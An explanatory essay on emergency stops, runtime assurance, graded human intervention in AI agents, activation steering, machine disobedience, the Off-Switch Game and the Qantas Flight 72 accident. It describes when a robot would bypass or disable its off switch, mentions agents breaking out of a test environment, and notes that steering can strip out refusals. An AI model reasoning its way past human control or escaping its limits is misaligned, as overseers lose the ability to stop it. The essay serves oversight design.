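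The loop does not protect against every fault. If something crushes the cable and presses its two wires together, the current can bypass the button. If the relay's contacts weld shut, the motors stay powered. To guard against these faults, designers commonly use two loops and two relays in series, with a circuit that prevents the machine from restarting unless both relays have opened.

Many newer machines send the stop signal over a data network. Their designers keep the same principle by having the machine stop unless a message arrives every few milliseconds. The regular signal to AI chips that Mark Nitzberg suggested would work the same way. It would have the same drawback, because a fault in the transmitter would shut down chips that were working normally.

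### How a simple controller can keep the power on

Cutting the power protects people only if the machine is safe without it. An aircraft in flight or a robot balancing on two legs can fall if it loses power. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design that provides a simple form of protection for such machines while the power stays on.

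They were trying to solve a different problem, which was that factories were afraid to upgrade their software. In one of their examples, a plant never adopted an improved process because the last change to the same code had stopped production completely. Simplex lets a new or complicated controller do the work while a simple, verified one stands by. A modern version goes through these steps many times a second:

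1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine back to safety from there. Engineers calculate these recoverable states in advance, and the edge of the set is the safety boundary.
4. If the predicted state is inside the boundary, the machine carries out the command, even though the monitor can't tell whether it is a good one.
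5. If the state is outside, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
6. Once the machine is well inside the boundary again, the complex controller resumes.

The boundary at which the simple controller takes over must leave enough room to prevent the accident. If a vehicle needs 0.8 metres to brake, the boundary must be at least 0.8 metres from the wall.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. According to their report, these changes could improve the computer's performance but could not degrade it. Cutting the power would have let the pendulum fall. Their design includes a safety controller for machines like this, which do not fail harmlessly by themselves.

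The Boeing 777 airliner is a larger example. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle. "Simple" here means that engineers understand the controller well and have little left to verify, not that the power is off.

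The simple controller also doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. A delivery robot's backup can keep it on the pavement without being able to deliver a parcel.

Sha sets three conditions. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the software that supervises the switch. The simple controller must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed may occur. A Simplex design that fails the first condition has the common-cause problem again, no matter how carefully engineers have verified the simple controller.

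Sha's example of a sorting program is closer to the work of an AI agent. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, while a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow, verified program does the sorting instead. The company whose agent paid suppliers from an out-of-date file could similarly use a small separate program to compare every account number with the current supplier register and hold back any payment that did not match. If the checking program read the same out-of-date file as the agent, it would approve every wrong payment.

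### A delivery robot with a learned controller

Engineers now use the term runtime assurance for designs, including Simplex, that check a controller's commands during operation and correct or replace unsafe ones. They especially want to use it with neural networks, whose behaviour they can rarely verify in advance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot intended for jobs such as delivering parcels in cities. To be safe, the robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path.

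The complex controller was a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. Two versions of a standard path-following method backed it up, one of which was slower but could recover from more situations than the other. Verifying one version took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The monitor made a decision every 50 milliseconds, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

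In three runs on an urban test track, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path. The simple controllers took over three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds each time. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the route, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities there. Three runs are too few to show how the design would handle rare failures, and the neural network seems to have driven fairly well by itself.

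Earlier tests on circular tracks were more demanding because the researchers injected faults while the robot was driving. They also varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the robot's position. The table gives the largest deviation they recorded at each setting, across three curvatures and three arrangements of the simple controllers.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest distance from the path | Within the 1 m limit? |
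|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | No |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | No |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m | No, with three violations |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | Yes |

In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, the real robot strayed by more than eleven metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues chose a longer look-ahead by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends on testing as well as proof.

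A simple backup can also fail when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) compared several designs on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross rough ground with unexpected ice. With an older runtime-assurance design, the robot fell after two of the four waypoints. It completed the course in 55.5 seconds with their own backup controller alone, and in 45.3 seconds when that backup supervised a learning controller. They report a single result for each design, so the times are only a rough guide. In separate trials, a real robot with the new design stayed safe when people kicked it, pushed it sideways and dropped loads of about 1.8 kilograms on its back.

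The new backup copes with changing ground because it updates its model of the robot from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new control rule each time it takes over. This requires a mathematical solver that runs while the robot is moving. The robot can handle more situations than it could with a fixed rule, but engineers have more software to verify.

### Stops that nobody has used for years

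A control that people rarely use can stop working without anyone noticing. Contacts corrode, brakes wear, and an electrician may disconnect a wire during other work and forget to reconnect it. Fail-safe wiring reveals some of these faults, but not a welded relay or a worn brake. Workers who switch off every evening with the robot standard's separate function for normal stops also no longer test the emergency stop by accident.

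The usual answer is to test it on a schedule. Suppose a stop develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years, a rate of 0.02 per year, and each test finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. On average, a fault begins halfway between two tests, so the stop is out of action for roughly 0.02 × T/2 of the time, where T is the interval between tests in years:

- with monthly tests, about 0.08% of the time, or one use in 1,200;
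- with yearly tests, 1% of the time, or one use in 100;
- with no tests at all, there is a 33% chance that the stop is dead after 20 years.

A stop with this fault rate would need a test about every five weeks to fail only once in 1,000 uses, as assumed earlier. With yearly tests, the stop and an independent control system would fail together once in 100,000 occasions instead of once in 1,000,000. Frequent tests are easier to keep up when the control is simple, since testing a single button takes a minute and testing a panel of twelve settings may take days.

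The test has to cover everything from the button to the brakes. If a technician presses the button while the robot is standing still, she learns that the relay opens but not whether the brakes can stop a moving arm. Tests can also introduce shared faults. If a technician recalibrates the control and safety sensors on the same afternoon with the same faulty gauge, both will have the same error. Sites can reduce this risk by having different people test the two systems on different days.

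The operator of an AI agent can run similar drills. In a test account with no real money, someone ends the agent's task and revokes its credentials, then checks from another computer that its requests have stopped and that no other program has restarted it.

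## The case for graded intervention and a view into the machine

A well-tested stop halts everything the machine is doing, but most faults affect only part of its work. For example, a gripper may be four millimetres out of place, one supplier's account number may be wrong, or a car may be about to park on the roots of a tree. Someone who can only stop the machine must either give up all its work or accept the error.

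*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a third option, called intervention, in which the user changes what an automated process does for a limited time or in a single case. The system stays active in the background, ready to take over again, and the process then continues as before. Herrmann compares this with a knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to one cup, while the next person still gets the usual coffee. If the knob changed every later cup, turning it would be a reconfiguration, and people who share the machine could no longer rely on it to work as they expect. If nearly everyone turns the knob, though, the preset amount may need to change.

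### Parking beside a tree

Herrmann describes an intervention interface with three parts. It gives the user a selective view of the process, so she doesn't have to watch everything. It shows the steps she could take, or suggests one. Its controls let her start, end and, if necessary, revise an intervention quickly and easily.

His main example is a car with automatic parking. The driver chooses a space and starts the manoeuvre, and the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. If a group of preschool children approaches, she can halt the car until they have passed and then let it continue. If it is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can take over and park it herself. She could also let the car keep parking itself but tell it, just this once, to change direction further from the obstacle.

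These are the first three of Herrmann's six levels of intervention. The table shows all six with his examples, some of which come from other machines.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process, or rejects a decision for now | Parking waits until the children have passed |
| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while, or alters one decision | The driver parks the car herself |
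| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | The car changes direction further from the tree |
| 4 | Changes a setting to find out what happens | A route planner avoids one road to see whether rush-hour trips get faster |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a coming period or for future cases | A garden gets less water for several days |
| 6 | Adjusts several connected processes and allows for side effects | A smart home delays several energy-hungry jobs until the sun is back |

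The levels rank interventions by the mental effort they require, chiefly how much the user has to plan and how closely she has to follow the results. A designer who wants to rank interventions by how drastic they are needs a different scale. Halting the car, for example, is at level 1 because it takes one simple decision, but it disrupts the manoeuvre more than changing the turning distance, which is at level 3.

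Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, but did not test them. He knows of individual controls that fit the idea, such as the party button on a heating system, but of no complete intervention interface. Laboratory studies are difficult because interventions respond to exceptional problems that researchers can't reproduce on demand. The six levels are a useful checklist for designers, but nobody has shown that operators do better with all six than with two.

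### The brake assistant that stays off

Some trucks have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway and pulls in close ahead, the assistant may brake although the truck driver doesn't want it to. According to Herrmann, some drivers switch the assistant off in these situations and occasionally forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that pauses it for a preset time. The assistant then switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

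A few lapses can account for most of the time a driver spends without an assistant. Suppose a driver needs the assistant off for 20 seconds at a time. She switches it back on promptly 19 times out of 20, but the other time she forgets and drives for four hours without it. On average, each use of the switch leaves her unprotected for 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 14,400 = 739 seconds, or about 12 minutes. A button that always restores the assistant after one minute cuts the average to 60 seconds.

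The advantage disappears if the new button is so convenient that drivers press it more than twelve times as often as they used the old switch. Automatic restoration also has a risk, since the other car may still be close ahead when the minute runs out. With a timed bypass in a process plant, a supervisor decides whether to restore the protection, which suits a control room better than the cab of a moving truck.

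If a driver presses the button at every junction, Herrmann would take this as a sign that the assistant needs changing. The assistant could use location data to suspend itself near motorway entrances and show a clear warning in the cab while suspended. The manufacturer can discover this pattern only if the truck records each intervention.

### Why people put off pressing stop

Herrmann also argues that people are reluctant to use an emergency stop because it can interrupt work at great cost and require a slow restart. They tend to let a doubtful process run instead, and may then handle the problem with improvised workarounds that may break the rules.

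Suppose a full stop costs a plant €10,000 in lost production, and an uncorrected fault would cause €100,000 of damage. Stopping saves money, on average, only if the operator thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the fault is real (10,000/100,000). If she can instead hold the process for a few minutes at a cost of €500, and the hold prevents the damage just as well, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so she can act on much weaker evidence.

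Herrmann gives no figures for how often people avoid a stop because it would be disruptive. The argument also applies only where a stop is very disruptive. Restarting an escalator takes little effort, yet riders in Somerville still didn't press the stop button.

### Slowing, redirecting and isolating an agent

Scientists, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss priorities for AI safety. The consensus that followed includes ten principles for managing AI agents, one of which is interruptibility. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

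Under this principle, developers should build shutdown and override controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. A message telling the agent to stop doesn't meet this condition, because it works only if the model reads it and acts on it. If the agent's harness blocks the next request, the model's response makes no difference.

Developers should also provide steps between normal running and termination. For the agent that paid suppliers from an out-of-date file, they might look like this:

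1. Throttling: the harness sends at most one payment a minute.
2. Pausing: it holds the next payment and keeps the record of the task, so that the agent can continue later.
3. Isolation: it blocks the agent's access to the payment service and the network.
4. Termination: it ends the task.

The company that uses the agent decides how serious a problem must be to trigger each step. IBM has proposed a similar "containment ladder", which starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover.

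An operator may also want to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the job. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, for instance, lets a user correct its approach while it works. But a correction given in words works only if the model understands and follows it. Redirection is therefore less dependable than the four steps above, unless the operator also enforces the new course by changing the agent's permissions.

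The Singapore principle also covers actions the agent has already taken. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should be able to reverse the effects of those actions when necessary. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into bundles that an operator can undo as a unit. This would work for edited files but not for money that has already reached a supplier's bank.

The guidance has broad support among developers, and regulators in several countries ask for parts of it. It is based mainly on published rules and companies' descriptions of their own practices, not on trials that compare graded controls with a plain stop.

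### Finding the fault before correcting it

A wider choice of controls is of little use to someone who can't tell what is wrong. Introspection, meaning access to a machine's internal state, helps them locate the fault, choose the smallest correction and decide when the machine can resume. This access can come from logs, measurements or the machine's reports about itself.

When the parking car heads for the tree, the driver sees the same movement whatever the cause. Herrmann distinguishes faults in sensing, deciding and acting, and each calls for a different correction:

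- A dirty camera may be hiding the soil around the tree. The driver can wipe the lens.
- The camera may show the soil clearly while the software treats it as ordinary ground. She can set a greater distance for this manoeuvre.
- The software may have chosen the right turning point, but the car rolls past it. Changing the distance won't cure that, so she should take over and have the car repaired.

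Herrmann mentions that a brave driver could stand between the car and the tree, so that the sensors detect an obstacle and the car turns sooner. That might work even if she has no view inside the machine and no idea why the car was going the wrong way, but she would have to do it again the next time.

With a view inside, she can also judge when to hand control back. If the camera was dirty, she can check that the tree now appears in the picture. With only a stop button, she would have to restart the manoeuvre and see whether the car went wrong again. In the payment example, the log might show that the agent had read account numbers from last year's file. The employee could replace the file, let the agent prepare three payments without sending them, and resume the run once the numbers matched the current register. She would have no reason to revoke the agent's key or change the model.

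Records of earlier cases let an operator test a correction before using it. In another of Herrmann's examples, an AI system warns that pressure fluctuations mean a pump will soon fail, and the plant operator suspects that the system's warning threshold is too low. She could leave the pump running, with a spare ready, to see whether it fails. More cautiously, she could look up the pumps that failed in the past and check whether the system would still have warned of each failure with a higher threshold.

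All of this depends on readings that are accurate, and a faulty machine may produce false ones.

### Changing a model's internal values

An AI agent's log records the text that went into the model and the text that came out, but not the calculation in between. During that calculation, a language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, which it changes layer by layer. Activations exist only while the model is running, whereas its weights stay the same from one use to the next. In activation steering, an operator changes the activations during the run without changing the weights.

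The simplest method has four steps:

1. Researchers collect passages that express a concept, such as politeness, and passages that do not.
2. They run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. They average each set, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the difference to a length of 1. The result, **w**, is the direction that separates the two sets.
4. While the model writes, they add a multiple of **w** to its activations **h** at that layer: **h′** = **h** + α**w**.

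With lists of two numbers, the averages might be (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives **w** = (0.6, 0.8). At a strength α of 10, activations of (1, 3) become (7, 11). A negative α pushes the model away from the concept, and an α of zero leaves the model unchanged. An operator can therefore adjust the effect gradually and switch it off, which makes steering look like an ideal graded control. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has and its customers normally do not.

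The same direction can also be used to detect the concept. Multiplying **h** by **w**, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two small open models from Google, with 500 concepts in each test. In the detection test, the method ranked a passage that contained the concept above one that did not about 94% of the time. The figure was 93% for another language model that read the passages and 91% for counting words, so for these artificially generated passages, looking inside the model added little to what was visible in the text.

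For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the user's request, and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. They compared steering with adding an instruction to the prompt and with LoRA, a common way of retraining a model by adjusting a small number of extra weights.

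| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Retraining with LoRA | 0.615 |
| Steering with a specially trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, which researchers can label with concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the request.

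Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for autoencoders. They report scores close to LoRA's on the same benchmark when researchers select and label the features with a supervised method. That would be a large improvement, although LoRA scored well below a plain instruction in the original test.

### What else changes when a model is steered

Steering a language model to change one behaviour often changes unrelated ones too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three models and measured changes across nine areas of safety. They steered the models to invent fewer facts, show less bias or stop refusing harmful requests. Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, worsened most, by up to 76%. Steering against invented facts also shifted the models' political answers, by as much as 25% to the right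 in one case and 28% to the left in another. These are the worst cases, and the effects varied widely with the model and method.

The adjustment an operator might most want is to make a model refuse more. Siu and colleagues left this adjustment out, partly because earlier research had found that it makes models refuse all requests, including harmless ones. A finely adjustable control then has the same effect as a crude one.

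*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) mapped the side effects more fully, across 67 behaviours and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. On average, steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The effects were sometimes asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

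An operator can forecast some of this. By studying only the unsteered model, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker in 68% to 78% of the cases their method flagged. A tester could use such forecasts to decide where to look first, but they are wrong too often to replace the test.

Newer steering methods have overtaken prompting on AxBench's own measure, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the lead disappears when side effects are counted more broadly. The paper compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on 15 measures. Any form of activation steering that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere. On the smaller of the paper's two models, one of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting,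 but it lowered the relevance of answers by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

The side effects can also grow when conditions differ from those of the original test. When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller model requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English, relevance fell more under 11 of the 13 methods they compared, including prompting. The intended effect usually persisted, so an operator who checked only that effect would have missed the larger drop in relevance.

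Steering still has two advantages over prompting. Its strength can be adjusted, whereas nobody can reliably make a written instruction 30% stronger. It also does not rely on the model to follow an instruction, which matters when an operator is intervening because the model has ignored one. The experiments on refusal support this second point, because Siu and colleagues removed more than half of the refusals that training had built in, in two of the three models. An intruder with the same access could do the same.

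Most of these tests, however, involved small models answering single requests, and AxBench and its successor mainly measured how well a model could work a given concept into its answer. The results do not show whether steering could correct a large agent halfway through a long task. For now, an operator who wants a small, predictable correction would usually do better to change the agent's instructions or permissions.

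### The cost of extra controls

Someone has to learn, test and secure every control a designer adds. To make their map of side effects, Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 texts for each model, even though they steered only one behaviour at a time. Their measurements don't cover what happens when an operator combines two adjustments.

Temporary changes also affect people who did not make them. Herrmann points out that if a resident overrides a home alarm, the security company must be able to verify that the resident did it. In a workplace, colleagues need to know whether an intervention is still active and who was allowed to start it. Many employees will reject an AI system's decision only if they expect their managers to support them, so the override button may go unused even where the technology works.

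Designers can limit the burden by arranging controls in a fixed order. Four independent switches for throttling, pausing, isolation and termination have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A single selector with the same four steps and a normal position has five settings, and the operator always knows which direction is more severe. However, she can't combine steps, such as isolating the agent and throttling it at the same time.

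The main reply to the objection is that a system can have both finer controls and a full stop. Industrial robots already have both, and the emergency stop overrides the technician's pendant in every mode. An AI agent can have the same arrangement if the stop uses its own credentials and runs on a different computer from the finer controls.

A separate stop doesn't help an operator who spends too long on the finer controls before using it. If the payment agent sends €500 to a wrong account every 30 seconds, an employee who takes ten minutes to find the cause lets through another 20 payments, worth €10,000. She should pause the agent first, if pausing is safe, and then read the log. If payments continue after the pause, she should end the task without looking for the cause.

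## The case for letting the machine limit or refuse a command

In all the designs described so far, a person has the final say. But operators make mistakes, react too late, or give orders they have no right to give. A robot's enabling device already protects against one such mistake by stopping the arm when a frightened technician grips harder. Some engineers want machines to go further and limit or refuse commands that would cause harm.

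In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017), Briggs and Scheutz imagine three commands that a robot should refuse. A distracted owner who thinks his household robot has reached the dining table tells it to pour olive oil, and the robot pours the oil onto a hot stove. A passenger who is late for work orders his self-driving car to speed up on black ice. A prankster sends a care robot to buy him a pizza while the elderly woman it is looking after dozes on a park bench. The owner and the passenger are entitled to give orders but have misjudged the situation, while the prankster has no right to command the robot.

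### How an airliner limits its pilots

In an Airbus A330, most of the pilot's controls have no mechanical link to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The pilot moves a sidestick, and computers work out how far to move each surface, so they can change a command before it takes effect. Airbus uses this for envelope protection, a set of automatic limits that keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), lists five protections, which limit pitch, roll, speed, load factor (the force of a manoeuvre on the airframe) and angle of attack.

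The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a pilot raises the nose too far, the angle passes a critical value, the wing rapidly loses lift, and the aircraft stalls. When the computers detect that the angle has passed a threshold, they move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down, even if the pilot is pulling the sidestick back. They overrule the pilot much as a Simplex monitor overrules a complex controller.

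The protections need reliable data, so the aircraft gives them up in steps as faults accumulate:

- In normal law, all five protections are active.
- In alternate law, which follows certain faults, the aircraft loses some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack. Others work differently.
- In direct law, which follows further faults, there are no protections, and the surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's inputs.

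The computers therefore lose authority as their information becomes less reliable, but this leaves pilots with the least protection when the most equipment has failed.

### Robots that decline an order

Briggs and Scheutz programmed a small humanoid robot to run through a checklist before carrying out an order. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, and can do it now. It then checks whether its role obliges it to obey the person giving the order, and whether obeying would break a rule or cause needless damage.

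The robot stood near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because its sensors detected no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking was unsafe. It stepped off the table only after the person promised to catch it, which the person did. The robot could not check that promise, and Briggs and Scheutz concede that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall.

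In a second experiment, they asked people to order a robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which the robot had just built. When the robot obeyed without protest, everyone had it knock down the tower it had built. When it objected and finally made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 people left that tower standing. The robot had no safety reason to object, so the result also shows that a machine's protests can sway people who would have been right to insist.

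Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, compares a useful refusal to that of a guide dog, which will not lead its handler into the path of a car. Mirsky's model also looks beyond the immediate order. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It should then propose another route to the same destination. How far a machine may go depends on how much it already does by itself:

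| Level | The machine's normal role | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows a fixed routine | None, although a stop caused by a faulty motor may look like disobedience |
| 1 | Supports a person's work | A grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| 2 | Does well-defined parts of a task alone | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in the way |
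| 3 | Works alone in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a human surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Works alone within limits that people set | A warehouse robot enters a forbidden zone in an emergency |
| 5 | Works alone in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

At level 2 the machine only declines to act, while at level 3 it takes control from a person. Mirsky puts vehicles that override their operators at level 3, so an A330 that lowers its nose against the pilot's sidestick would belong there. The boundaries are not always firm. A level 1 machine by definition leaves the decision to the user, but the grammar checker in the example overrules the user.

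Mirsky wrote in 2025 that disobedience at level 4 and above was rare because machines could not yet deliberate well enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later crossed the limits of their test environment, but no emergency justified it. Mirsky also warns that an attacker could persuade a machine capable of disobedience to override its own safeguards. For now, Mirsky would confine such machines to settings where they and their users share goals, with clear boundaries that designers control.

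### When a robot has reason to keep its off switch

Refusing to start is usually safer than refusing to stop. The robot on the table stays where it is if it refuses to walk, but a machine that refuses to stop keeps doing whatever it was doing.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

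Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2;
- switching off: 0;
- deferring to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for a robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot believes a proposed action could be good or bad. The human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so her choice supplies information that the robot lacks.

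Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once, when e = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, a robot that only maximises expected value will bypass her. If she decides by tossing a coin, for instance, deferring is worth only 1.

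The limit of 40% is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts without asking. This is no coincidence. Let p be the probability that the action is good, with the same stakes of +10 and −10. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, and the two are equal when e = 1 − p. The more confident the robot is, the fewer human errors it will tolerate:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
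|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

A robot should sometimes limit or refuse a person's command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of how to do it.

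Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot very unsure of itself. In the paper's simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warranted was more likely to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The model assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human, which is hard to arrange in practice. It also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by having chance set the value first and showing it only to the human. The model covers only one decision, so it can't represent a system that learns over many rounds to avoid interruption. The human's decision is also the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information, and only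 then decide whether to act.

The model also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the delay lowers the payoff by 4 in the example above, even a perfect judge is no longer worth asking, because the payoff from asking falls to 6 − 4 = 2. The harm from delay is the strongest argument for automatic protection in an aircraft that is about to stall. However, the constant error rate may make people's judgment look worse than it is. In the paper's own version of human error, people choose wrongly more often when little is at stake, so someone who is careless about minor decisions could still judge a potential disaster well.

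The robot itself also has to estimate its confidence and the human's error rate. If its confidence is misplaced, the same calculation leads it to overrule a person who is right.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. One of the A330's three air data units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as speed and angle of attack, began sending false readings. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted at least 119 injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

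The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors so that the computers could detect a false reading. If one reading differed too much from the middle of the three for more than a second, the computers rejected its air data unit for the rest of the flight. They handled shorter errors in sensors 1 and 2 as follows:

1. When either sensor's reading jumped, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
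2. At the end of that period, they took one new average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3.
3. They then returned to normal operation, in which they limited how quickly the average could change.

On Flight 72, one false reading started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with sensor 1 at 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 at 2.3 degrees, an average of about 26 degrees. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a related correction for high-speed flight added another 6. The sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first pitch-down and about 2.8 seconds in the second.

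If the computers had used the middle reading instead of an average, one sensor's false readings would not have mattered. Airbus avoided this method because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor on the left. The design protected against this common-cause failure but remained vulnerable to a single faulty unit.

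The captain had better information than the computers. He had seen the speed and altitude on his own display fluctuate while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so he was flying by the steady readings. The flight computers were still using data from the unit he had stopped trusting.

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, a 2024 paper by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, discusses automated systems with high autonomy and high authority. All three words in the title fit Flight 72 and the later Boeing 737 MAX accidents. On Flight 72, the data were wrong, and the computers had the authority to act on them against the pilot. Chimes and false stall warnings sounded repeatedly in the cockpit, but no message before the first pitch-down indicated a problem with the flight controls.

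### Limiting the machine's authority

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had pushed an A330 or its sister model, the A340, nose-down. One case in that time is about 0.36 per 10 million hours, while the certification guidance allowed up to one per 10 million for a failure this serious. The rate is only a rough estimate because it rests on a single accident, and it measures only how often the protection caused harm. The protection's value also depends on how many stalls it prevented over the same hours.

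Defenders of such protections can point to three safeguards, and Flight 72 tested all of them.

The computers' authority was limited, especially near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a faulty unit. The high-speed correction works only with the landing gear and flaps retracted. When Airbus simulated a false stall response just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse outcome than it did on Flight 72.

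The check for agreement between sensors failed at one moment, when the computers skipped the comparison. Airbus has since redesigned the calculation. Each flight computer also does its calculations twice, on separate channels. This second check worked, but only during the second pitch-down, when disagreements between the channels switched the aircraft to alternate law. The switch removed the stall protection and left only the 6-degree correction, which helps explain why the second drop was milder.

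The crew could also remove the source of the error. The cockpit has an OFF button for the air data from each unit, and pressing the right one should have stopped the false readings while leaving the stall protection to work with the other two sensors. But the faulty unit reported a fault only in the half that tracks the aircraft's position and movement, so the crew got no message to switch off its air data. Maintenance staff on the ground told the crew 28 minutes after the first pitch-down that this unit seemed to be the common factor, but they recommended no action. The crew also believed that the aircraft was in direct law when it was in alternate law. According to the ATSB, Airbus later issued procedures for crews who face the same failure.

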